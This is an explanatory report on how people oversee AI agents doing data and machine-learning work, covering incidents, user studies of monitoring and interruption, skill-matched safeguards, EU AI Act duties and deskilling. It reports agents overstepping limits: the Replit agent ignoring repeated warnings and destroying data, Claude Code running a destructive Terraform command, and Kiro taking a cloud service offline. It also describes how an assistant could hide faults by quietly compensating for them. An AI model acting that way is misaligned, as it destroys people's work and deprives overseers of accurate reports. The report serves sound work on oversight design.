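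SaaStr counted 11 warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes. Nothing in the platform enforced these warnings, which were only text for a language model to interpret. An approval prompt before the destructive command might have helped, since Lemkin had good reason to refuse the command. But he hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of the application shared one database, so he could have mistaken the command for a harmless change to test data. Separate databases would have protected him without his needing to know how the application was set up. Replit introduced them after the accident, along with better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

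The other accident happened to someone with far more technical experience. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted his online courses' database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev began his career as a Java developer and teaches data engineering. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, his courses cover Terraform, the program Claude Code used to delete the database.

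Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, and uses a state file to track the ones it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He then asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

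While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer, and he didn't notice when the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. Grigorev let it continue because that seemed logical. But the state file now listed the live systems, so Terraform deleted them along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours later.

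An ordinary approval prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because Grigorev had seen the command announced and agreed with it. The command was a reasonable way to remove duplicates. It was disastrous only because the state file had been replaced, much as the invoice file's history caused the harm in the example from Hossain and colleagues. A dry run listing everything Terraform was about to delete would have been much more likely to help. About an hour earlier, Grigorev had noticed a problem because a list was unexpectedly long, and this list would have included the live database.

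Deletion protection, which makes the cloud service refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off, could have saved the database even if Grigorev had skimmed the list. A backup outside Terraform's control would have made the loss easier to repair. He has since added both, and a program restores a backup every day to check that it works. He also reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

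## Watching and interrupting a running assistant

When an assistant works alone for an hour, or three work at once, an operator can't run every command herself, as Grigorev now does. She has to check in now and then, notice when something is going wrong, work out what has happened, and then stop the assistant, correct it or take over.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described four ways they oversaw agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it ran and reviewing its finished work. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

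### Why taking over is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was the first clear statement of the difficulty. It is about industrial plants where automatic controllers had replaced manual control. Designers thought people were unreliable, so they automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator then had to watch the controller and take over when it failed.

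Watching an automated plant and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running, but they are out of practice. They also don't know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to act quickly after an alarm must decide with very little information.

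Operators of a machine-learning platform usually have more time to think than plant operators, because a training run can wait. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But a chat assistant's job changes with every request, unlike the plant equipment that operators were trained to watch, which did the same job every day, so the assistant's operator may not know what normal behavior looks like.

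### A training run that goes wrong

Suppose the clinic's data scientist asks the assistant to train a neural network on a year of glucose-sensor readings, a job that takes six hours. The platform reports the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, for the readings the model learns from (training loss) and for readings the pipeline has set aside (validation loss). Both should fall, but after two hours the validation loss begins to rise.

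How soon he finds out depends on how often he looks. If a check takes c minutes, faults begin at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute of an unnoticed fault costs the equivalent of r minutes of his time, then checking every T minutes costs him, per minute of running,

c/T + λrT/2.

The second term contains T/2 because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The total is lowest when

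T = √(2c/(λr)).

If a check takes two minutes, one fault occurs every ten hours, and each minute of wasted computing counts as half a minute of his own time, he should look about every 69 minutes. If the assistant were changing a live model and each minute of an unnoticed fault did a hundred times as much harm, he should look about every seven minutes. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that he recognises the fault whenever he looks.

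To recognise an abnormal loss, the user needs to know what the loss should be at that point in the run. Bainbridge recommended displaying target values, but noted that this is harder when the right value changes during the process. For a training run, the interface could draw the curve from an earlier successful run behind the current one. It should also sound an alarm when the two diverge, because nobody will watch a curve for six hours.

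He then has to work out the cause, and the same alarm can have several.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Overfitting | Stop, and keep the version saved before the rise |
| Both rise and keep rising | The model is changing too much at each step | Go back to a saved version and make the steps smaller |
| Both jump when a new file loads | A fault in the data, such as different units | Stop, fix the file, and restart from before it loaded |
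| One brief jump, then recovery | Ordinary noise | Let it continue |

To tell these apart, he needs both curves, the times at which files loaded, and a list of everything the assistant has changed. The list matters because an assistant can hide a fault by correcting for it. Bainbridge described controllers that compensated for a developing failure until it was beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An assistant that returns to a saved version whenever the loss jumps could produce a fairly smooth curve from a file full of bad readings. A count of restarts beside the curve would reveal this.

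The assistant can do some of the diagnosis. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while a person checked whether the results made physical sense. At the clinic, the assistant could trace the jump to a file, and the clinician could look at the glucose values in it.

Finally, the operator has to act. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, but some processes, like an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. Pausing a training run loses little work if the platform saves the model regularly. A deployed model is more like the aircraft, because doctors may be waiting for its predictions, so the operator would normally restore the previous version rather than switch the model off. The interface also has to make clear what its stop button stops,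 because interrupting the assistant may leave a job it started still running on the cluster.

When a person takes over from an assistant, the assistant has to stop making changes, and it has to be told what the person changed before it resumes. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research tool that handles both. Its agent browses the web and runs code, and the user can pause it at any point and take control of its browser. The screen then confirms that the user is in control and prompts them to tell the agent about any changes. Grigorev had no such arrangement when he and Claude Code were both working with Terraform's state file.

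People don't always get the chance to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents and identifies 12 types of failure, including some where people had no timely opportunity to step in and some where an intervention or handover failed. The incidents come from public collections of reported harms, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They do show that whether people can stop an agent depends heavily on how an organisation deploys it. When Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, the affected customers had never dealt with the agent and had no way to stop it.

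### Supervising several tasks at once

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

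The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found it tedious to reconstruct what had happened while they were busy elsewhere, and several wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and continue from there.

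The researchers later tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve other people each judged eight finished results, four with the new display and four with the original. When they correctly identified a wrong result, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. They judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new display and 35 with the original, but the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each. Their average confidence in those mistakes was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. The new display apparently helped people identify errors faster but didn't help them catch more. The study is small, and because the runs had already finished, it doesn't test whether people interrupt in time.

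*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied how people supervise coding agents while the agents are running. It first interviewed 14 developers, who usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They most often missed the questions and errors, so an agent could sit waiting for an answer without anyone knowing. Reading everything would not solve this, because the developers typically ran three agents at once and, in measurements the paper cites, coding agents write six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads.

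ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run side by side and shows every agent's status on one dashboard, where a card blinks when an agent needs attention. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six programming tasks and worked without it on another.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
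| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. A dashboard can show the operator which session needs attention, but she still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. The increase in speed is also weak evidence about quality, because participants didn't have to review the code.

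### What people do as they gain experience

The largest study of how people supervise running agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It divides Claude Code sessions into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

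People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (Anthropic has since introduced an option, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a classifier checks each action first, so running without manual approval no longer has to mean running without any check.)

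Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to gather test results or diagnostic information 21% of the time, and to seek approval 11% of the time. These stops especially help a beginner, who doesn't have to notice anything herself. But an assistant that has confidently misread "the latest data" won't ask which data she meant. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. There is no obvious standard for the right moment, and Mozannar and colleagues settled on Magentic-UI's rule for interrupting the user by trying it out.

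### Better-aimed supervision or complacency

Anthropic takes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This interpretation is plausible because approval fatigue makes constant prompts a weak safeguard. Users who have seen hundreds of sessions may also know which signs of trouble to look for.

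The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. Suppose something goes wrong in 8% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's, because the experienced user attempts harder tasks. If every interruption responds to a real error, the new user, who interrupts 5% of turns, catches about 63% of the errors. The experienced user interrupts 9% of turns but catches only 45%.

People's judgement may also not have changed. Someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. If people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved actions one by one and 21% when they didn't, however experienced they were, an increase in automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and Claude was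 slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who trusted Claude less may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know when Claude made a mistake and whether the user stopped Claude before the mistake did damage. They could then follow the same people over time on comparable tasks. If supervision becomes better targeted, the share of errors that people catch should hold steady or rise as they approve fewer actions, and they should interrupt fewer turns that are going well. If people become complacent, that share should fall, especially for errors that produce no warning. The number of interruptions could rise in either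 case. The OpenAI figures on human intervention have the same limitation, because they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

A laboratory experiment can supply the missing information because the researchers plant the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They nearly always did some checking of their own, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work. For 34 of the 43 defects they left in, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

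Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that frequent use of agents alone makes someone a better supervisor, although 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Seeing an obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often but were better at recognising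 a defect when their checks revealed one. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

A clinic could run a similar test on its own staff, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failures would make operators stop trusting it. It would be safer to replay recorded training runs, some with known faults, and ask staff when and how they would have stepped in.

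## Matching oversight to skill, and keeping the skill

The clinician may need a warning that might only slow the data scientist down, and she may not understand a figure that he finds very informative. An assistant could treat them differently, but it would first need to estimate what each of them knows.

### Asking about skill, or inferring it

The simplest way to gauge a user's skill is to ask, and a question with a checkable answer would be more useful than a self-rating. Self-ratings are a poor guide because, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a topic well judged AI answers no better than anyone else. The assistant could ask, for example, how accurate a model would be if it declared every patient healthy and 5% of them had the disease. Someone who answers 95% and adds that the model would be useless can probably read an evaluation report. They may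 still not know how to restart a server safely, so the assistant would need a separate question about operations.

An assistant could also infer skill from the conversation, as the model in Anthropic's study of Claude Code did. But the signals that model used, such as precise directions and corrections, can mislead. A clinician who asks for "adults with a fasting glucose reading, excluding gestational diabetes" is precise only about medicine. A user who keeps correcting the assistant may be an expert or may be confidently wrong. Anthropic's model also had whole transcripts, whereas an assistant has to word its first reply after a single message. Even with whole transcripts, Anthropic reports only that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions.

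### What goes wrong when the estimate is wrong

Once the assistant has estimated the user's skill, it can adapt its wording, how much detail it shows, what it lets the user do, and whether a colleague has to approve the user's actions.

| What adapts to the user | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A clinician accepts "AUC 0.84" without knowing what it measures | A data scientist reads that the model is "quite good" and has to ask for the figures |
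| Detail shown at first | A beginner gets 12 figures and can't tell which one matters | The size of the test set stays hidden from someone who would have noticed a problem |
| Permissions | A beginner can release a model that nobody has reviewed | An engineer can't roll back a bad model at night |
| Sending a deployment to a colleague | The release goes ahead without a second opinion | Routine requests fill the colleague's queue, and he stops reading them closely |

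Showing detail in stages has a drawback even when the estimate is right. CoAutoML hides technical detail until the user asks for it, but a beginner may not know there is anything to ask for.

A single rating poorly describes people who are expert in one subject and beginners in another. If a clinician scores 5 out of 5 for domain expertise and 1 each for machine learning and operations, her average is 2.3. An engineer who scores 5 for operations and 1 for the other two has the same average but needs almost the opposite help. An assistant should keep a separate estimate for each skill and adapt each part of its answer to the relevant one. When the clinician asks about a failed release, the assistant could discuss the patients in medical terms and explain the server error in plain language.

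How much an assistant should depend on its estimate varies with the cost of a mistake. Suppose the user is competent with probability q, that reading an unnecessary warning costs a competent user c minutes, and that missing the warning costs a beginner h minutes on average. Hiding it saves time only if qc > (1 − q)h, or

q > h / (h + c).

If the warning takes half a minute to read and a beginner who misses it loses 30 minutes on average, the assistant should hide it only when it is more than 98% sure that the user is competent. If a beginner can look up a technical term in a minute, the assistant needs to be only 67% sure to use the term without explaining it. A rough guess about the user's skill is therefore good enough for choosing words, but rarely for removing a safeguard.

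The case for adapting assistants to users' skill rests partly on interviews. Starkova and Howley cite Xin and colleagues, who interviewed 16 machine-learning practitioners and concluded that automated model-building tools should adapt their interface and jargon to the user's expertise. Interviews can't show that adaptation helps people catch errors, and neither can the CoAutoML study, because all 16 of its participants were novices using the same design. A proper test would randomly assign people an adaptive or a fixed assistant and count the errors they let through. The fixed version should put a plain sentence first and the technical figures directly below it. It would be a strong competitor because it could serve different readers without having to estimate their expertise.

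### One retraining run, three people

The clinic could also divide the work by role. Suppose the clinician asks the assistant to retrain the diabetes model on recent records. She has permission to start a training run but not to release a model, so the assistant sends the evaluation to the data scientist. If he accepts it, the platform engineer approves the release.

| Person | Can check | Probably can't judge |
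|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether these are the right patients and their values make sense | Whether the test was fair |
| Data scientist | The split, the metrics and signs of leakage | Whether clinical practice has changed |
| Platform engineer | The version, the effect on running services and the way back | Whether the model is any good |

Suppose that the clinic's doctors adopted a lower glucose threshold for diagnosing diabetes partway through the period the records cover. Of the 2,000 patients in the test set, doctors used the old threshold for 1,500 and diagnosed 90, of whom the model catches 76. They used the new threshold for the other 500 and diagnosed 50, of whom the model catches 29. The data scientist sees that the model catches 105 of 140 cases, a sensitivity of 75%, and accepts it. The engineer confirms that the release is the version the data scientist reviewed and that she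 can restore the previous version.

The new threshold will apply to every future patient, and the model's sensitivity under it is only 58%. The clinician knew the threshold had changed but not that this mattered for training. The data scientist would have known it mattered, but nobody told him about the change. All three did their jobs properly, but nobody checked whether the old diagnoses meant the same thing as the new ones.

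Adding reviewers doesn't help much with an error like this. If three people each catch 60% of errors and all check everything independently, together they would catch about 94% (1 − 0.4³). If each checks a different part, they would catch only 60% of the errors within the parts and might catch none of the errors between parts.

Before training, the assistant could ask the clinician whether anything about diagnosis, measurement or the clinic's patients has changed. It should forward her answer in her own words along with the evaluation, and show the results separately for each period. Someone also has to decide how many needless blood tests the clinic will accept, and that decision doesn't clearly belong to any of the three jobs. Someone has to look at the results a year later, when the diagnoses arrive.

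Role permissions also have a weakness, because they follow job titles. The engineer's work requires her to release models, so she can release any model, including one whose evaluation she can't interpret. The clinic could require the data scientist's approval as well as hers, but it would need a rule for when he is on holiday. Leaving the old model running until he returns would usually be safest, though the engineer should be able to roll back a harmful release without waiting for him.

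### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers the design of these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do the things below, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies the list to the clinic.

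| What overseers must be able to do | Who at the clinic could do it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | The data scientist for its error rates, the clinician for implausible values |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output | All three |
| Interpret the output correctly | The clinician and the data scientist together |
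| Disregard, override or reverse an output | The clinician, for a particular patient |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | The engineer |

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The article doesn't define competence and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so the clinic could divide oversight among three people. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

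Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the clinic, because a diagnosis could arrive after the clinic had deleted the record of how the system made its prediction.

The requirement about automation bias may be less effective than it seems, because people can know that AI makes mistakes and still miss a particular one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on cognitive forcing and approval prompts support this argument, because changing only the design led people to catch more errors.

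### When the duties would apply

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. For products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Whether a model is high-risk depends on what it is for, and running it through a chat assistant doesn't by itself make it high-risk. The International Bar Association explains that AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. A commercial product that predicts diabetes could well qualify, but a model that a hospital builds only for its own patients may not, because EU medical-device law can exempt such models from outside assessment.

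The chat assistant is a separate AI system, and its status is less clear. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Under the amendment, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience aren't safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health are. An assistant that lists yesterday's runs is probably not a safety component, but one that can replace the model doctors are using might be.

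The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up copy of the amended text. The clinician's trial run would therefore usually be exempt, but releasing the system could bring the duties into effect. An organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, by the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. A clinic that trained its own high-risk model through chat could then be responsible for the design requirements of Article 14 as well as the staffing requirements of Article 26.

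High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining the same model on newer records seems unlikely to count, but adding new inputs or switching to another kind of model might. An operator can request either in one sentence, so the assistant should explain the difference before it starts.

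The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The amendment lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, a separate proposal from December 2025 would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether, while letting the Commission adopt specific rules for them later. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the wider medical-device reform, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports, but the reform is not yet law.

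The clinic already has a related duty under Article 4, which since February 2025 has covered AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The July amendment softened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, taking into account their knowledge and the context of use, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

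### What developers learned with and without an assistant

Training staff once won't be enough if their skills decline as they use the assistant, or never develop. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how an assistant affects learning on the job. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write full solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

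The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the available marks. (The gap is reported as 17% in the paper, and the averages as 50% and 67% in Anthropic's summary.) The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are closest to the work of overseeing an assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to fix its own mistakes. The median person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

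People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and people without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap probably understates the saving, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved a significant amount of time, partly because people without it struggled with basic Python, so Shen and Tamkin added Python hints to the main study. A beginner without these basics might therefore save more time than these developers did, but the pilot group with AI also did much worse on the quiz than the group without it.

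Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them by habit.

| Habit | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
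| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But people chose their own habits, so the better learners may have known more to begin with. The random assignment shows that having the assistant reduced learning overall, but not that people in the bottom rows would have learned more with different habits.

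The last row is the most worrying for oversight. These people were slow and asked many questions, so they may have looked careful, but they left the diagnosis to the AI. An operator who asks the assistant what is wrong after every failed run, and then whether the repair worked, could spend years this way without learning to diagnose a failure herself. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra effort seems to help only if it involves thinking about the problem.

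The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what people would remember in six months. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them less reason to learn than a job would. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation from the user. Balepur and colleagues found weaker understanding among some agent users, which gives this some support. In the typical Claude Code session that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users of such agents regularly practice planning but get much less practice with the details they need to spot a bad command.

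### Whether assistants can also teach

Other evidence suggests that an assistant need not prevent learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, and then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no detectable difference to their improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability and independent effort. This fits the habits in the Trio experiment, where some people used the assistant and still learned. But the study did not randomly assign effort, and more motivated people may both try harder and improve faster.

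*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It inferred AI use from patterns in their practice records. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Of the newer users who reached one of these competitions, those whose practice had shifted more towards the patterns associated with AI use tended to do better without AI. The paper's explanation is that the competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. An organisation can't tell from AI-assisted work which way someone is using AI, so it has to test people without the assistant to find out what they have learned.

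Developers report both effects. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents said they used AI to learn new technologies, but a high proportion also reported a steeper learning curve in understanding them. One participant had become more willing to use tools that they barely understood. That willingness is useful when trying out a chart, but more of a concern when the user can release a medical model.

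A study by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite, may be the most relevant evidence for people like the clinician. Non-technical consultants performed better on data science tasks with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. An assistant could therefore let the clinician run a model every week without making her any better at judging one.

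Design and training can probably change this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when they received metacognitive feedback, which prompts them to consider how they are working. Feedback on earlier work may also help, as it seemed to in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some products have modes meant for learning, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode.

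The adaptations that protect a beginner can also keep her from improving. If the assistant hides the test results from the clinician and sends every release to the data scientist, she never sees what he looks for. This would be a waste, because most of the gain from expertise in Anthropic's data came between the novice and intermediate levels. The data scientist could explain each decision in a sentence or two, such as "I rejected this because the same patients were in both halves of the data". Before the next review, the assistant could ask the clinician what she expects him to object to.

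The data scientist needs practice too. Shen and Tamkin studied people acquiring a skill, but Bainbridge described plant operators who already had one and lost it through disuse. Once a month, the data scientist could diagnose an old failed run from its logs before seeing the assistant's explanation, then compare both diagnoses with the confirmed cause. The clinician could take a similar test on evaluations, some with planted faults. If her requests keep succeeding but her unaided score hasn't risen after six months, the clinic should keep sending her releases to the data scientist.
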